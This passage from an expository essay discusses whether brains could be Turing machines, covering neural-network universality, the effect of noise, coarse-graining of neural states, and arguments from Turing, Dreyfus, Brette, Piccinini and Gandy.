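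The rest of the network is a finite control, much like the 19 neurons for the adder. It has one extra difficulty, which is that a stack must change only when the current rule calls for it. The obvious solution is to multiply the stack's value by a control signal, and the computer scientist Jordan Pollack had conjectured that universal networks need such multiplications. Siegelmann and Sontag managed without them by using inhibition. Let c be 1 when the network should pop the top bit b, and 0 when it should leave the stack alone. The new value is

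σ( σ(4q − 2b + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c) )

For the stack 1 0 1, q is 55/64 and b is 1. If c is 1, the two inner terms are 7/16 and 0, which gives the popped stack. If c is 0, they are 0 and 55/64, which leaves the stack unchanged.

The simulation is also fast, taking four network steps for each step of the Turing machine, plus some time to read the input. Because these networks can simulate a universal Turing machine, a single network can carry out any computation. Siegelmann and Sontag needed at most 1,058 units for this, and Piotr Indyk later reduced the number to 25. No general method can determine whether a given unit in such a network will ever reach an activity of 0, because that method would solve the halting problem. An algorithm can answer the same question for a net of on-off neurons, as it can for any finite automaton.

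### How many bits survive

The digits of two activity levels now encode the tape, so a longer tape needs more precise levels. If two stacks of k bits differ only in the bottom bit, their values differ by 2/4^k. If noise can shift an activity level by up to ε in either direction, the bottom bit remains readable only if ε is less than 1/4^k.

With noise of 1% of the range, ε is 0.01 and the stack can hold three bits, since 1/4³ (about 0.016) is larger than ε and 1/4⁴ (about 0.004) is smaller. The stacks 1 0 1 and 1 0 0 have values of 0.859 and 0.828, so 1% noise leaves them distinct. But 1 0 1 1 and 1 0 1 0 differ by only 0.008, so the same noise can make one look like the other. Popping the stack to reach the lower bits does not help, because each pop multiplies the error by four.

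A different code would not help much. With 1% noise, the range from 0 to 1 has room for only about 50 levels that can be reliably told apart, or 5.6 bits per unit. In Siegelmann and Sontag's code, ten bits require noise below one part in a million, and a thousand bits require noise below one part in 10^602.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) describes software that builds networks to simulate Turing machines on ordinary hardware. It sets every weight directly from a machine's rule table, or an equivalent table for stacks, without any training. One version of the stack network uses base 40 instead of base 4, so each pop multiplies rounding errors by 40. Even with 53 binary digits of precision, it can pop only about nine times before the errors overwhelm the stored values, which is enough to check whether eight parentheses pair up correctly. A base-4 version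 is more stable, but its number format has 24 binary digits, which hold only about 12 stack bits.

The library can also produce a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. This network finds the symbol under the head by searching a record of its past steps. It therefore needs no extra precision, but the record grows with every step.

### Weights that contain the answer

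Siegelmann and Sontag also found that if the weights can be any real numbers, not only fractions, the networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can. One such function tells whether a given machine halts on a given input. All the pairs of a machine and an input can be numbered. Let w be the number whose nth base-4 digit is 3 if the machine in the nth pair halts on its input, and 1 if it does not. This number exists, although no Turing machine can compute its digits. A network with w as a weight can load it into a stack, pop digits until it reaches the nth, and read off whether the machine halts.

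Such a network only looks up answers in an infinite table, and nobody could set the weight w without already having the table. The look-up is also slow, because a table for n-bit inputs has 2^n entries (over a million for 20 bits), and Siegelmann and Sontag's general result requires exponential time. Noise of 1% would leave at most the first three answers readable. Rounding w to any finite number of digits would make it a fraction, and a Turing machine could then simulate the network.

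*Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (Abadie, Hutter and Bölcskei, 2026) proved that for every continuous function of a number between −1 and 1, there is a fixed network of at most 5,320 units that approximates the function more and more closely the longer it runs. The size limit is the same for every function, so the weights must distinguish one function from another. There are more continuous functions than computer programs, so for most functions the network must have a weight whose digits no program can generate.

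Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014), in *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, attributed the same extra power to networks whose weights and connections change over time, even when all the weights are fractions. But their model allows any schedule of changes, including an uncomputable one, which can supply the uncomputable information. Kleene's synapses added no such power because they changed only in response to the net's own activity.

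### What noise takes away

The networks with rational weights need exact activity levels, although they do not need uncomputable numbers. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces such networks to finite automata, which can recognise only regular languages. This holds however long the network runs and whatever real numbers its weights contain. In their model, noise moves the network to a random nearby or distant state after every step. The probabilities of these moves must vary smoothly, at least within each of a few regions, which is a mild condition. The network counts as recognising a language if it classifies every string correctly with a probability that exceeds 1/2 by some fixed margin.

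A noisy network can have infinitely many states, but its future answers depend on the probabilities of those states. If the states stay within a bounded range, smooth noise blurs the probabilities so much that only finitely many distributions differ enough from one another to change the network's answers. The counting argument for finite automata then applies, with these distributions in place of states.

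The theorem also covers networks of spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses. Without noise, such a network could store unlimited information in the exact times of its pulses. Noise in these times limits the network just as noise in activity levels does. Maass and Orponen describe the network's state by listing when each neuron fired during a short window. For a biological neuron, they suggest a window of 30 milliseconds with at most 15 pulses.

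Maass and Orponen also proved that for every regular language, some network can recognise it without errors, provided the noise never exceeds a certain small size. Such a network can correct its values at every step. Suppose an activity level should be either 0 or 1 and noise shifts it by at most 0.1. Applying σ(2x − 0.5) returns it to exactly 0 or 1. This method would ruin a stack stored as a single number, because the small differences it removes are the lower bits of the stack.

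Gaussian noise has no maximum size, although very large shifts are very unlikely. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that networks with this kind of noise are weaker than finite automata. For each such network, there is a number r such that only the last r symbols of a string can affect the answer. The network therefore cannot reliably determine whether strings of any length begin with 0, which a finite automaton with three states can do.

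This is because at each step the network has at least a small chance, c, of landing in a state that does not depend on its previous state. Any difference that the first symbol made therefore shrinks by at least a fraction c at every step. If c were 1%, less than 0.005% of the difference would remain after 1,000 steps.

This would seriously limit the brain's memory only if c were large enough to matter within a lifetime. If c were 10^−20 and the network took a thousand steps per second, the loss guaranteed by the theorem over a century would be less than one part in ten million. The same reasoning applies to a laptop, whose circuits also have thermal noise. Both theorems assume that the network's possible states stay within a fixed range, so they do not apply to a network with an expandable tape.

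### Pools of neurons and assemblies

Like the clerk in the previous section, a network with a tape must avoid mistakes. Kleene thought error-free neurons were unrealistic. He also thought it implausible that an organism would rely on a single neuron for important information, and suggested that parallel copies of a net could keep the chance of failure small. John von Neumann developed this idea in 1956. If each of 101 neurons is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong less than once in 10^22 occasions.

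Maass and Orponen point out that duplication never brings the error to zero, and that a result delivered by a single noisy unit is no more reliable than that unit. Neurons that share inputs may also all make the same mistake.

Maass and Natschläger, in *A Model for Fast Analog Computation Based on Unreliable Synapses*, studied a related arrangement in which the activity of a pool of spiking neurons represents one continuous value. Larger pools are more precise, but precision improves slowly with size. If each neuron fires with probability 1/2, independently of the others, a pool needs 2,500 neurons to reduce the typical error in the fraction firing to 1%. An error of one part in a million, which a ten-bit stack in Siegelmann and Sontag's code requires, would take 250 billion neurons, about three times as many as a human brain has. Ten separate pools, each either mostly on or mostly off, could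 store the same ten bits with a total of about a thousand neurons.

Models closer to biology therefore spread their memory over many neurons. One of them is the assembly calculus, which the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced in 2020. It divides the brain into areas, each with many randomly connected neurons. At each step, only the k neurons with the strongest input in each area fire, which is a simple model of inhibition. A synapse grows stronger when its sending neuron fires just before its receiving neuron. If the same stimulus is present for several steps, the activity settles into a stable set of k neurons, called an assembly, which can represent a word or a concept.

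The basic operations act on whole assemblies. One copies an assembly into another area, a second links two assemblies so that they overlap more, and a third merges two assemblies into a new one. Papadimitriou and colleagues argued that, under certain assumptions, a system with these operations could in principle carry out arbitrary computations. But the number of neurons limits its memory. An area of ten million neurons with assemblies of ten thousand has room for only 1,000 assemblies that share no neurons. It can hold more if the assemblies overlap, but still a finite number.

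| Model | Where the memory is | Limit on the memory |
|---|---|---|
| McCulloch–Pitts net | Which neurons are firing | N bits for N neurons |
| McCulloch–Pitts net with a tape | Mostly on the tape | None, if the tape can grow |
| Siegelmann–Sontag network | Digits of activity levels | None without noise; about three bits per stack with 1% noise |
| Assembly calculus | Assemblies and the synapses that hold them together | The number of neurons and the precision of synapses |

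Only the models with a growing tape or exact numbers can simulate every Turing machine. Since neurons are noisy, a growing tape outside the brain is the more realistic of the two. The brain would then only have to act as the control, as the 19 neurons do for the adder on a small scale. Duplication could make this kind of control highly reliable.

These constructions show that networks of parts somewhat like neurons can perform universal computation. They are weak evidence about how the brain is wired, because in each case a mathematician chose the connections to suit the proof. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that neither of them took "the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation", and Kleene concluded only that "it could be this way". Bates knows what every weight in the compiled networks does, but says this would not be true of a network that had learned the same task. Bates also does not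 settle how much the weights could change before the simulation failed.

Piccinini finds it ironic that people later cited the 1943 paper as evidence that the brain computes, since McCulloch and Pitts had heavily simplified neurons so that logic and Turing's mathematics would apply to them. Evidence that the brain computes would have to come from real neurons, beginning with whether their activity divides into discrete states.

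## Whether the brain has discrete states and a rule table

A Turing machine is always in one of finitely many internal states, and a fixed table determines what it does next. But a brain's voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, no master clock divides its activity into steps, and its connections change while it works. Critics conclude that the brain cannot be a Turing machine, or even a finite automaton. Their objection combines the claims that the brain has no discrete states, no fixed rules, and no written table.

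### Grouping continuous states

The voltages in ordinary computers are continuous too, so continuity alone cannot rule out discrete states. Turing (1950) said of machines that jump from one definite state to another: "Strictly speaking there are no such machines. Everything really moves continuously." A light switch passes through intermediate positions, but for most purposes we can ignore them. Turing gave the example of a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it. A table with six entries, for three positions and two lever settings, is enough to predict what the wheel will do.

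Coarse-graining, the grouping of many fine physical states into a few classes, does not always produce such a table. It does so only if, for each input, all the fine states in one class lead to the same next class. Let C(x) be the class of a fine state x, and let F(x, u) be the fine state that follows x when the input is u. The condition is

if C(x) = C(y), then C(F(x, u)) = C(F(y, u)) for every input u

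If chance affects the steps, all the fine states in a class must instead give the same probability of moving to each class.

A bistable switch, which tends to stay in either of two positions, can meet this condition. Suppose its voltage lies between 0 and 1, and any change that would take it past either limit stops at that limit. At each step a pulse may raise or lower the voltage by 0.6. The circuit then moves the voltage halfway to the nearer limit, and noise shifts the result by up to 0.1. Call voltages from 0 to 0.3 "low" and voltages from 0.7 to 1 "high".

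| Class now | No pulse | Upward pulse | Downward pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0 to 0.3) | 0 to 0.25: low | 0.7 to 1: high | 0 to 0.1: low |
| High (0.7 to 1) | 0.75 to 1: high | 0.9 to 1: high | 0 to 0.3: low |

Every entry falls within a single class, so the exact voltage never affects which class comes next. The table works because the circuit pulls the voltage back towards 0 or 1 at each step, before the noise can build up. If the noise could reach 0.2, a voltage of 0.3 could become 0.35, which is in neither class, and the table would fail.

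Turing considered this resistance to small errors an essential property of discrete-state machines. He wrote that in the universe as a whole, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills someone a year later. In a discrete-state machine, knowing the present state fairly accurately is enough to know the state fairly accurately many steps later.

A threshold unit, a crude model of a neuron, fails the test. Suppose each pulse adds 0.4 to the unit's charge, and the unit fires and returns to 0 when the charge reaches 1. If we group all charges below 1 as "quiet", the rule table has no correct entry for a quiet unit that receives a pulse, because a unit at 0.2 rises to 0.6 and stays quiet, while a unit at 0.7 fires.

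Probabilities do not solve the problem, because they would only be averages over units that behave differently. If all charges from 0 to 1 were equally common, a pulse would make a quiet unit fire 40% of the time. But a unit that has just fired has no charge, so it cannot fire at either of the next two pulses.

Smaller classes solve the problem, at least for this simple unit. Charges below 0.2 need three more pulses, charges from 0.2 up to 0.6 need two, and higher charges need one, which gives a correct table with three states. This table fails if the charge also leaks by 10% at each step without a pulse. A charge of 0.65 then falls to 0.585 and changes class, while a charge of 0.95 falls to 0.855 and does not. Another boundary at 0.667 would separate these cases, but it would require further boundaries, and so on without end, so no finite table describes the leaky unit exactly. Finer classes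 do make errors rarer.

Noise can make a finite rule table a better description of a network. Maass and Orponen's theorem on noisy networks implies that smooth noise blurs nearby states until only finitely many differ enough to change the network's answers reliably.

### Spikes, thresholds and noise in real neurons

Real neurons have features of both the switch and the threshold unit. A typical neuron in the cortex has a resting voltage of about −70 millivolts across its membrane. If its inputs raise this to around −55 millivolts, the neuron usually fires a spike, which peaks at about +30 millivolts and lasts about a millisecond. The size of the spike depends very little on the strength of the inputs, so "spike" and "no spike" are reasonable classes for a neuron's output at one moment.

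"Firing" and "silent" are poor classes for predicting what a neuron will do next. A single excitatory input often raises the voltage by about half a millivolt. If inputs simply added up and the threshold were −55 millivolts, a silent neuron at −56 would need two more inputs to fire, and a silent neuron at −65 would need twenty. Even the exact voltage is not enough, because the threshold changes. Rony Azouz and Charles Gray reported in 2000 that the threshold of neurons in the visual cortex of cats varied by several millivolts and was lower when the voltage had risen quickly. A reliable class would have to include the neuron's recent history, or the state of the ion channels that carry its effects.

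Chance also affects neural signaling, to varying degrees. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same currents into neurons in slices of rat cortex. The spike times drifted apart across trials when the current was constant, but repeated to within a millisecond when it fluctuated, more like the input a neuron normally receives. Synapses are less reliable, and at many in the hippocampus, more than half of the arriving spikes release no transmitter. A rule table for a circuit there would therefore have to give probabilities.

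A spike is all-or-none in size, but its timing can take many values. With a precision of one millisecond, a single spike in a 100-millisecond window can occur at about 100 distinguishable times, which is 6.6 bits of information.

Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that spikes are not digits. He defines a digit as a discrete state that has a clear place in a string and belongs to one of finitely many types that the system can reliably tell apart. Spikes do not occur in well-defined intervals, and different neurons are only partly synchronised, so there is no definite way to order their spikes into a string. The most important properties of spikes are their frequency and timing, which are graded. Some neurons send graded signals instead of spiking. In the 1990s researchers looked for repeating groups of three or four spikes that might form a precise code,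 but the patterns they found turned out to be statistical artefacts.

This is good evidence that neurons do not use a digital code like a computer's. It is weaker evidence against a finite table, because a table needs distinguishable states but not strings of digits. Piccinini himself accepts that a finite automaton can model what an unaided brain can compute.

The brain's lack of a master clock matters less than it seems, because a Turing machine's steps need an order but need not take equal time. Engineers have built processors without a master clock, in which each part signals to the next when it has finished. In an ordinary computer, the clock prevents one part from reading another part's voltage before it has settled. A part that read the bistable switch as its voltage passed 0.5, for instance, would find it neither low nor high. A brain that worked in digital steps would also need some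 way to prevent such early readings, and Piccinini finds no evidence of sufficiently precise control.

Discrete states are more plausible in larger groups of neurons. Like the switch, a network can settle into one of several stable patterns of activity and stay there until a new input pushes it into another. Movement also falls into categories such as walking, jogging and running, although speed varies continuously. Piccinini replies that the neural activity behind such categories is still graded. Under the coarse-graining test, we can ignore differences within a pattern unless they affect which pattern comes next, in which case the classes are too coarse.

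### Turing's reply to the argument from continuity

Turing wrote that the nervous system "is certainly not" a discrete-state machine, because a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. But he thought this would not reveal a digital imitation in his imitation game, where an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person only by exchanging typed messages.

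He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what such a machine would answer, but it could give the right sort of answer. If someone asked for the value of π, the computer could choose at random with these probabilities:

| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
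| Probability | 5% | 15% | 55% | 19% | 6% |

An interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

The imitation must also match how answers depend on one another. Suppose the analyser has drifted slightly and gives 3.15 all day. A computer that made a fresh random choice for each question would repeat its previous answer only about 37% of the time, and an interrogator who asked several times would notice. The computer could avoid this by choosing an error at the start of the day and storing it. In general, the computer has to reproduce the probabilities of whole sequences of answers, which is harder than Turing's example suggests but does not require continuous states.

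This reply concerns whether a digital computer can simulate the brain. It would not show that the brain itself goes through the computer's states, just as the computer's random choices among five answers do not show that the analyser contains a table of those answers. How closely a computer can approximate the continuous physics of a brain is a separate question.

### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

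The claim that the brain has no fixed rules often begins with human behaviour, in what Turing called the argument from informality. A person may have a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both lights appear together. The person might decide that stopping is safest, and this decision could cause another difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every eventuality.

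Turing reconstructed the argument as follows. If each person had a definite set of rules of conduct, people would be no better than machines. There are no such rules, so people are not machines. The argument is fallacious because people might be machines for some other reason.

Turing then distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept that someone can be conscious of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature that applies to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Turing thought that any machine, even one without discrete states, must be subject to complete laws of behaviour, so if people had no such laws, they would not be machines. But failing to find a complete set of rules of conduct is no evidence that laws of behaviour are missing. We look for those laws by scientific observation,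 and searching without success would never prove that they don't exist.

The same distinction applies to connections that change. Suppose that an animal squeaks at the first three pinches and then stops responding until it has rested. The rule "squeak if pinched" stops holding after the third pinch, but a table with four states, for zero, one, two and three recent pinches, covers the whole process and never changes. Turing argued that in a learning machine, the rules that learning alters hold only temporarily, while the rules that govern the learning stay the same. For a brain, the state must therefore include the strengths of its synapses, which makes the table vastly larger but lets it stay the same as the brain learns.

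The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known defender of the view that intelligent behaviour cannot be reduced to rules. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that digital programs lack three human abilities: fringe consciousness (a background awareness that guides attention), telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activities into four types and thought that programmers could handle only the two that do not depend on these abilities. He believed that significant progress on the other two would need computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known prototype.

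In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus also argued that rules for intelligent behaviour cannot be inferred from the laws of physics, although he accepted that human bodies obey those laws. Physical laws relate physical quantities, whereas a rule for intelligent behaviour would have to relate meaningful situations to suitable actions. In an example he took from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, a formula describes how a cyclist steers to keep from falling, but the cyclist is not applying it, even unconsciously. Dreyfus also argued that any rule has to be interpreted in a particular situation. If interpreting a rule always required a further rule, nobody could ever begin to act.

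These arguments count heavily against the idea that people act by consulting a complete set of rules of conduct. Turing had already rejected that idea, so they barely affect his argument about laws of behaviour. A program does not need a rule of conduct for each situation either. As a review of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books pointed out, a program that searches for promising strategies has no instructions that guarantee a solution, yet its states still follow from the program and its earlier states.

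Piccinini notes that large language models handle human language far better than systems built on explicit symbolic rules. They cope with many ambiguous sentences without a hand-written rule for each one, which supports Dreyfus's doubts about such rules. But Dreyfus was wrong to predict that such progress would need an entirely different sort of computer, because the models run on ordinary digital computers, whose circuits follow fixed rules at every step.

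### Machines that store no table

The remaining claim, that nobody will find a rule table written in the brain, is probably true, but an ordinary Turing machine does not contain one either. The eight-rule adder from the first section reads and writes only 0s and 1s on its tape. An engineer could build it from gears or relays, and the table would exist only in the engineer's notes. The 19 on-off neurons that could control the adder also contain no copy of its rules, because the rules are implicit in the neurons' connections.

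A universal Turing machine stores the rule table of the machine it imitates, but its own rules exist only in its construction. Any machine must have some rules built in this way, because a machine that had to look up all its rules would need more rules for looking them up, and so on without end.

Turing illustrated a stored rule with a mother who wants her son Tommy to call at the cobbler's every morning to see whether her shoes are ready. She can ask him each day, or put up a notice in the hall that he reads whenever he leaves for school. If Tommy began calling out of habit and stopped reading the notice, an observer could still describe his behavior by the same rule. Turing also called the book of rules in his account of human clerks a "convenient fiction", since real clerks remember what they have to do.

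Some systems fit a mathematical description without following stored rules or going through discrete steps. In *Brains as Computers*, Brette (2022) gives the example of the planets, whose motion obeys laws but does not consist of a finite set of operations. Similarly, the Hodgkin–Huxley model describes how a neuron's voltage changes. A computer can solve the model's equations in small steps, but the neuron's membrane does not take those steps.

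| System | Goes through discrete steps | Consults a stored rule |
|---|---|---|
| Person working from a written rule table | Yes | Yes |
| Adder built for one job | Yes | No |
| Planet in orbit | No | No |

The brain's lack of a written table shows only that it is unlike the person who has one. To tell whether the brain is more like the adder or the planet, we would need to know whether its activity passes the coarse-graining test.

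### Synapses as variables

Brette argues in *The Brain, In Theory* (2026) that nothing in the brain plays the part of a program. A natural candidate is the set of synaptic strengths, since McCulloch and Pitts showed that suitable connections let a network of on-off neurons compute any logical function. Brette replies that this result depends on a distinction between variables, which change as the network runs, and parameters, which the modeller can set at will. He argues that a real brain has no such division, because its synapses change by the brain's own processes and so are variables, just as the neurons' activity is.

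Brette then asks who or what could program the brain. Evolution cannot set individual synapses, because the genome contains no map of them, and natural selection does not work toward a goal. The brain does not program itself through learning either. Synapses change according to particular processes, and a cat cannot use those processes to make itself play chess. An observer might be able to rewire the cat's brain to play chess, but an observer might also be able to rewire a disorganised pile of transistors to do so, and the pile is not a computer. Brette concludes that neither a brain nor a person can literally be a computer, because neither is programmable.

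The argument against treating synaptic strengths as a program is persuasive, but it does not show that the brain lacks a rule table. The adder isn't programmable either, and it is still a Turing machine. If synapses are variables, they are part of the brain's state, as they already are in the fixed-table account of learning.

Computers also separate program from variables less sharply than Brette suggests. A universal Turing machine has its program on the same tape as its data and could overwrite it. The symbols on the tape count as a program because of how the machine uses them. People can likewise receive a program through their eyes or ears, without anyone adjusting their synapses directly. In 2022 Brette had allowed that an educated person who executes instructions might be a computer in a trivial sense, though a brain, a cat or a young child would not. That conclusion seems better than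 the stronger one in the book.

### Addressed memory

A stored-program computer needs a memory with separate, addressable locations so that the processor can fetch instructions and data as needed. Piccinini argues that neural tissue has no such memory. He is arguing against Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, according to which thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols. In the strongest form of the hypothesis, the brain stores and executes programs made of such symbols. To do this, it would need a digital code, processors, a separate memory and control circuits to keep track of the next instruction.

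Real networks of neurons process signals, store memories and learn at the same time, using the same connections. They hold information through continuing activity, changes in the strength of synapses and the growth of new ones. A typical population of neurons can store only the kinds of information its connections are suited to, whereas a computer's memory location can hold any string of the right length. Piccinini concludes that the evidence rules out stored digital programs in the brain.

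The psychologist Randy Gallistel agrees with part of this argument but draws the opposite conclusion. He and Adam King argued in 2009 that changes in synapses cannot account for what animals remember, and that brains must have a memory they can write to, read from and address. Gallistel (2018), in *The neurobiological bases for the computational theory of mind*, accepts that if memory were only a change in synapses, the brain would have no physical symbols. He looks for them in molecules inside neurons. *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a critical review of Gallistel and King's book, replies that it is not clear that the mechanisms neuroscientists already study are too weak to explain the abilities in question.

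There is some evidence for memory inside cells. Piccinini cites experiments in which Purkinje cells, a type of neuron in the cerebellum, learned to change the timing of their responses, and others in which RNA from trained sea slugs passed on a simple form of learning to untrained ones. Hessameddin Akhlaghpour showed in 2022 that RNA operations similar to those found in cells could in principle carry out universal computation. Piccinini answers that many things could compute if someone organised them properly, and that nobody has found the necessary control machinery in neurons. The molecules might only record which connections a neuron should keep. Any result would also have to become a pattern of spikes before it could affect behaviour.

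Two anonymous readers of Piccinini's paper objected that neurons might support a digital machine at a higher level of organisation, as a computer can run a virtual machine in software. Piccinini replies that a virtual machine needs a stored-program computer, whose existence in the brain is in dispute. He is right about virtual machines in the engineer's sense, but one of the readers also suggested that continuous activity might map cleanly onto discrete states at a higher level, which does not require a stored program. Engineers build digital circuits from transistors, which are continuous devices. Neural activity might also map onto discrete states in this way, but evidence from brains is needed to show it.

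Neuroscientists may have missed a digital architecture in the brain because their methods are too weak. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor whose design is completely known. They removed parts and analysed patterns of activity, but could not recover how the chip was organised. Piccinini replies that another team had already worked out the chip's operation from a detailed map of its transistors, and that the possibility of a hidden architecture is no reason to believe in one until someone finds signs of it. Still, the chip study shows that failing to find a digital architecture with such methods is weak evidence that there is none. Piccinini's case against a digital brain is stronger where it rests on what neurons are known to do, such as combining memory with processing.

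Even if he is right, a Turing machine does not need an addressed memory, because its head moves one square at a time. A person who has memorised the adder's table can recall a rule from a cue such as "state 3, symbol 0". Piccinini accepts that people can follow any instructions they can memorise until they run out of memory, and suggests that when they do so, some neural systems may approximate digital computation at a coarse level. His evidence therefore counts against the brain being designed like a laptop, but it does not rule out a brain acting as the control of a Turing machine.

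### Turing's Wager

A complete table for the brain could exist even if nobody could discover it by watching how people behave. Turing made this point about machines with a small program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. When someone gave it a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for an untried number, and suggested a thousand years as a reasonable limit on the search. Later writers have called this challenge Turing's Wager.

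Trying all 10^16 possible numbers at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years. A thousand years would be enough for about 16 billion of them, fewer than two in every million. If a unit of storage was one binary digit, the space could have held any one of about 10^301 different programs.

The main obstacle is finding the right program among all the others, not a lack of data. A sixteen-figure reply can carry about 53 bits, so some 19 replies might contain enough information to single out a program of 1,000 bits. Modern ciphers depend on the same difficulty, since an attacker may see many inputs and outputs and still have no practical way to work out the key.

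The mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that, for any finite experiment on a machine's inputs and outputs, some different machine would have given the same results, if there is no limit on the machine's size. For example, until someone tries the right number, a lock that opens for one sixteen-digit number behaves exactly like a lock that never opens. Behaviour also cannot distinguish two rule tables that always give the same outputs for the same inputs.

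In *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017) apply the argument to neuroscience. They acknowledge two advances since 1950. Researchers can now measure activity inside the brain, which rules out many possible descriptions, and computers can test thousands of candidate equations per second. But they still don't expect a full mathematical description of the brain in the foreseeable future, because nobody has proposed equations for many mental abilities and there are far more possible equations than any computer could test. They recommend modelling particular conditions and technologies, or looking for basic principles that would narrow the search.

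Scientists rarely find laws by testing every candidate, and physicists have found simple laws among infinitely many possible ones, so the number of possible equations is not a decisive reason for pessimism. Seeing inside a system can also change the problem completely. Anyone who could read the Manchester computer's store would have had Turing's program at once, and the team that mapped the 6502's transistors did not have to guess its operation from its outputs. For a brain, however, researchers would need to read the synapses and also know how they change and which differences between neural states affect what happens next.

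## Whether a Turing machine could simulate the physics of a brain

A program can simulate a continuous process without having the same states, as weather programs do with storms. So a Turing machine might be able to simulate even a brain that had no finite rule table. Whether it can simulate a brain depends on the physical processes in brains, although some philosophers have tried to derive the answer from the theory of computation alone.

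### The Church–Turing fallacy

Searle argued in 1992 that a digital computer can "demonstrably" simulate the brain, because by Church's thesis it can simulate anything that has "a precise enough characterization as a set of steps". Samuel Guttenplan made a similar argument in 1994, writing that if the relations between a brain's inputs and outputs are "well-behaved enough" for mathematics to describe, some Turing machine will be able to mimic them.

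Copeland and Piccinini call this kind of inference the Church–Turing fallacy. The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person can calculate by following a step-by-step method, and Searle gave no reason to think that a brain's operations are steps of that sort. Guttenplan's condition is too weak, because the halting function has a precise mathematical description but no Turing machine can compute it. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the thesis, Copeland concludes that Church's and Turing's arguments do not support claims about simulating physical systems. Whether a Turing machine can simulate every brain depends on the laws of physics.

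### Claims about physics that would settle the question

In 1985 the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that universal computers can simulate any physical system. The same year, the physicist David Deutsch independently argued that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate a system whose states form a continuum. He proposed, without proof, that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate every finite system that can exist. Copeland and Shagrir later stated an approximate version, which they named the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis. It holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy.

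Applied to a brain, the thesis should mean that a single program works for every length of time T and every permitted error ε. The program receives the brain's starting state and later inputs, to as many digits as it needs, and calculates a state that differs from the brain's actual state at time T by less than ε. If each case could have its own program, the thesis would be almost trivial, because for any one brain, length of time and permitted error, some finite table contains the right answers.

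Piccinini's entry on physical computation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a bold and a modest version of the physical Church–Turing thesis. The bold thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical system does. The modest thesis is only that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute, where "compute" means that someone could use the system to find the function's values. Piccinini gives six conditions for a computation to be usable in this way.

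| Condition | Example of a process that fails it |
|---|---|
| Observers can read the inputs and outputs without error | One whose output is an exact quantity with infinitely many digits |
| A rule that does not depend on the process links outputs to inputs | Radioactive decay |
| The process gives the same results when someone repeats it | Radioactive decay |
| A user can choose the input | Radioactive decay |
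| Someone could build the system | A machine whose parts shrink without limit |
| The system does not break down before it finishes | A machine that must run forever |

The modest thesis is plausible, since every computing device built so far computes only functions that a Turing machine can compute. But it could be true even if no Turing machine could simulate a brain. For example, the uncomputable influence on word choice imagined earlier would not count as a usable computation, because nobody could give it a chosen problem and read off the answer, but it would still prevent a Turing machine from simulating the brain. The Deutsch–Wolfram thesis is therefore the relevant one here, and Copeland's entry describes it as an open question.

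### Gandy's argument

Turing had analysed what a human clerk can calculate, and in 1980 his former student Gandy tried to do the same for machines. Gandy assumed that a machine's parts have a minimum size, that its signals have a maximum speed, and that it is built from a limited number of types of basic part. He also assumed local causation, meaning that each change depends only on the immediate surroundings of the parts that change. He proved that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a machine meeting these conditions can.

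Under these assumptions, only things within a signal's reach can affect a given part during one step. That region has room for a limited number of parts, which can be arranged in only finitely many ways in a discrete device, so a finite table can list what happens next in each case. For Rule 110, the row of black and white cells described earlier, the table has 2³ = 8 entries however long the row is. All the cells change at once, but a Turing machine can update them one at a time if it stores the old colour of the cell it has just changed.

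An accelerating Turing machine shows why the limits on size and speed matter. Each step of this imaginary machine takes half as long as the one before, so if the first step takes one moment, the machine completes infinitely many steps within two moments. To determine whether an ordinary Turing machine halts, it writes 0 on an answer square and simulates that machine, changing the 0 to 1 if the simulated machine halts. After two moments, the square shows the correct value of the halting function.

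If each step took half as long as the one before and the first took a millisecond, about as long as a spike, the fiftieth would take less than two billionths of a billionth of a second. Light travels about half a nanometre in that time, the width of a few atoms, so no signal could cross even a tiny component. Newtonian mechanics sets no such limit and seems to allow a series of ever smaller and faster machines, but the atomic structure of matter makes the series impossible.

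Relativity may permit another exception. Near some rotating black holes, an observer might receive, in a finite time, the result of a computation that had run forever elsewhere. Such a machine would be discrete and deterministic but would not satisfy Gandy's assumptions. It would also need unlimited material and would almost certainly break down. A brain on Earth is not in this kind of spacetime, so the exception would not apply to it.

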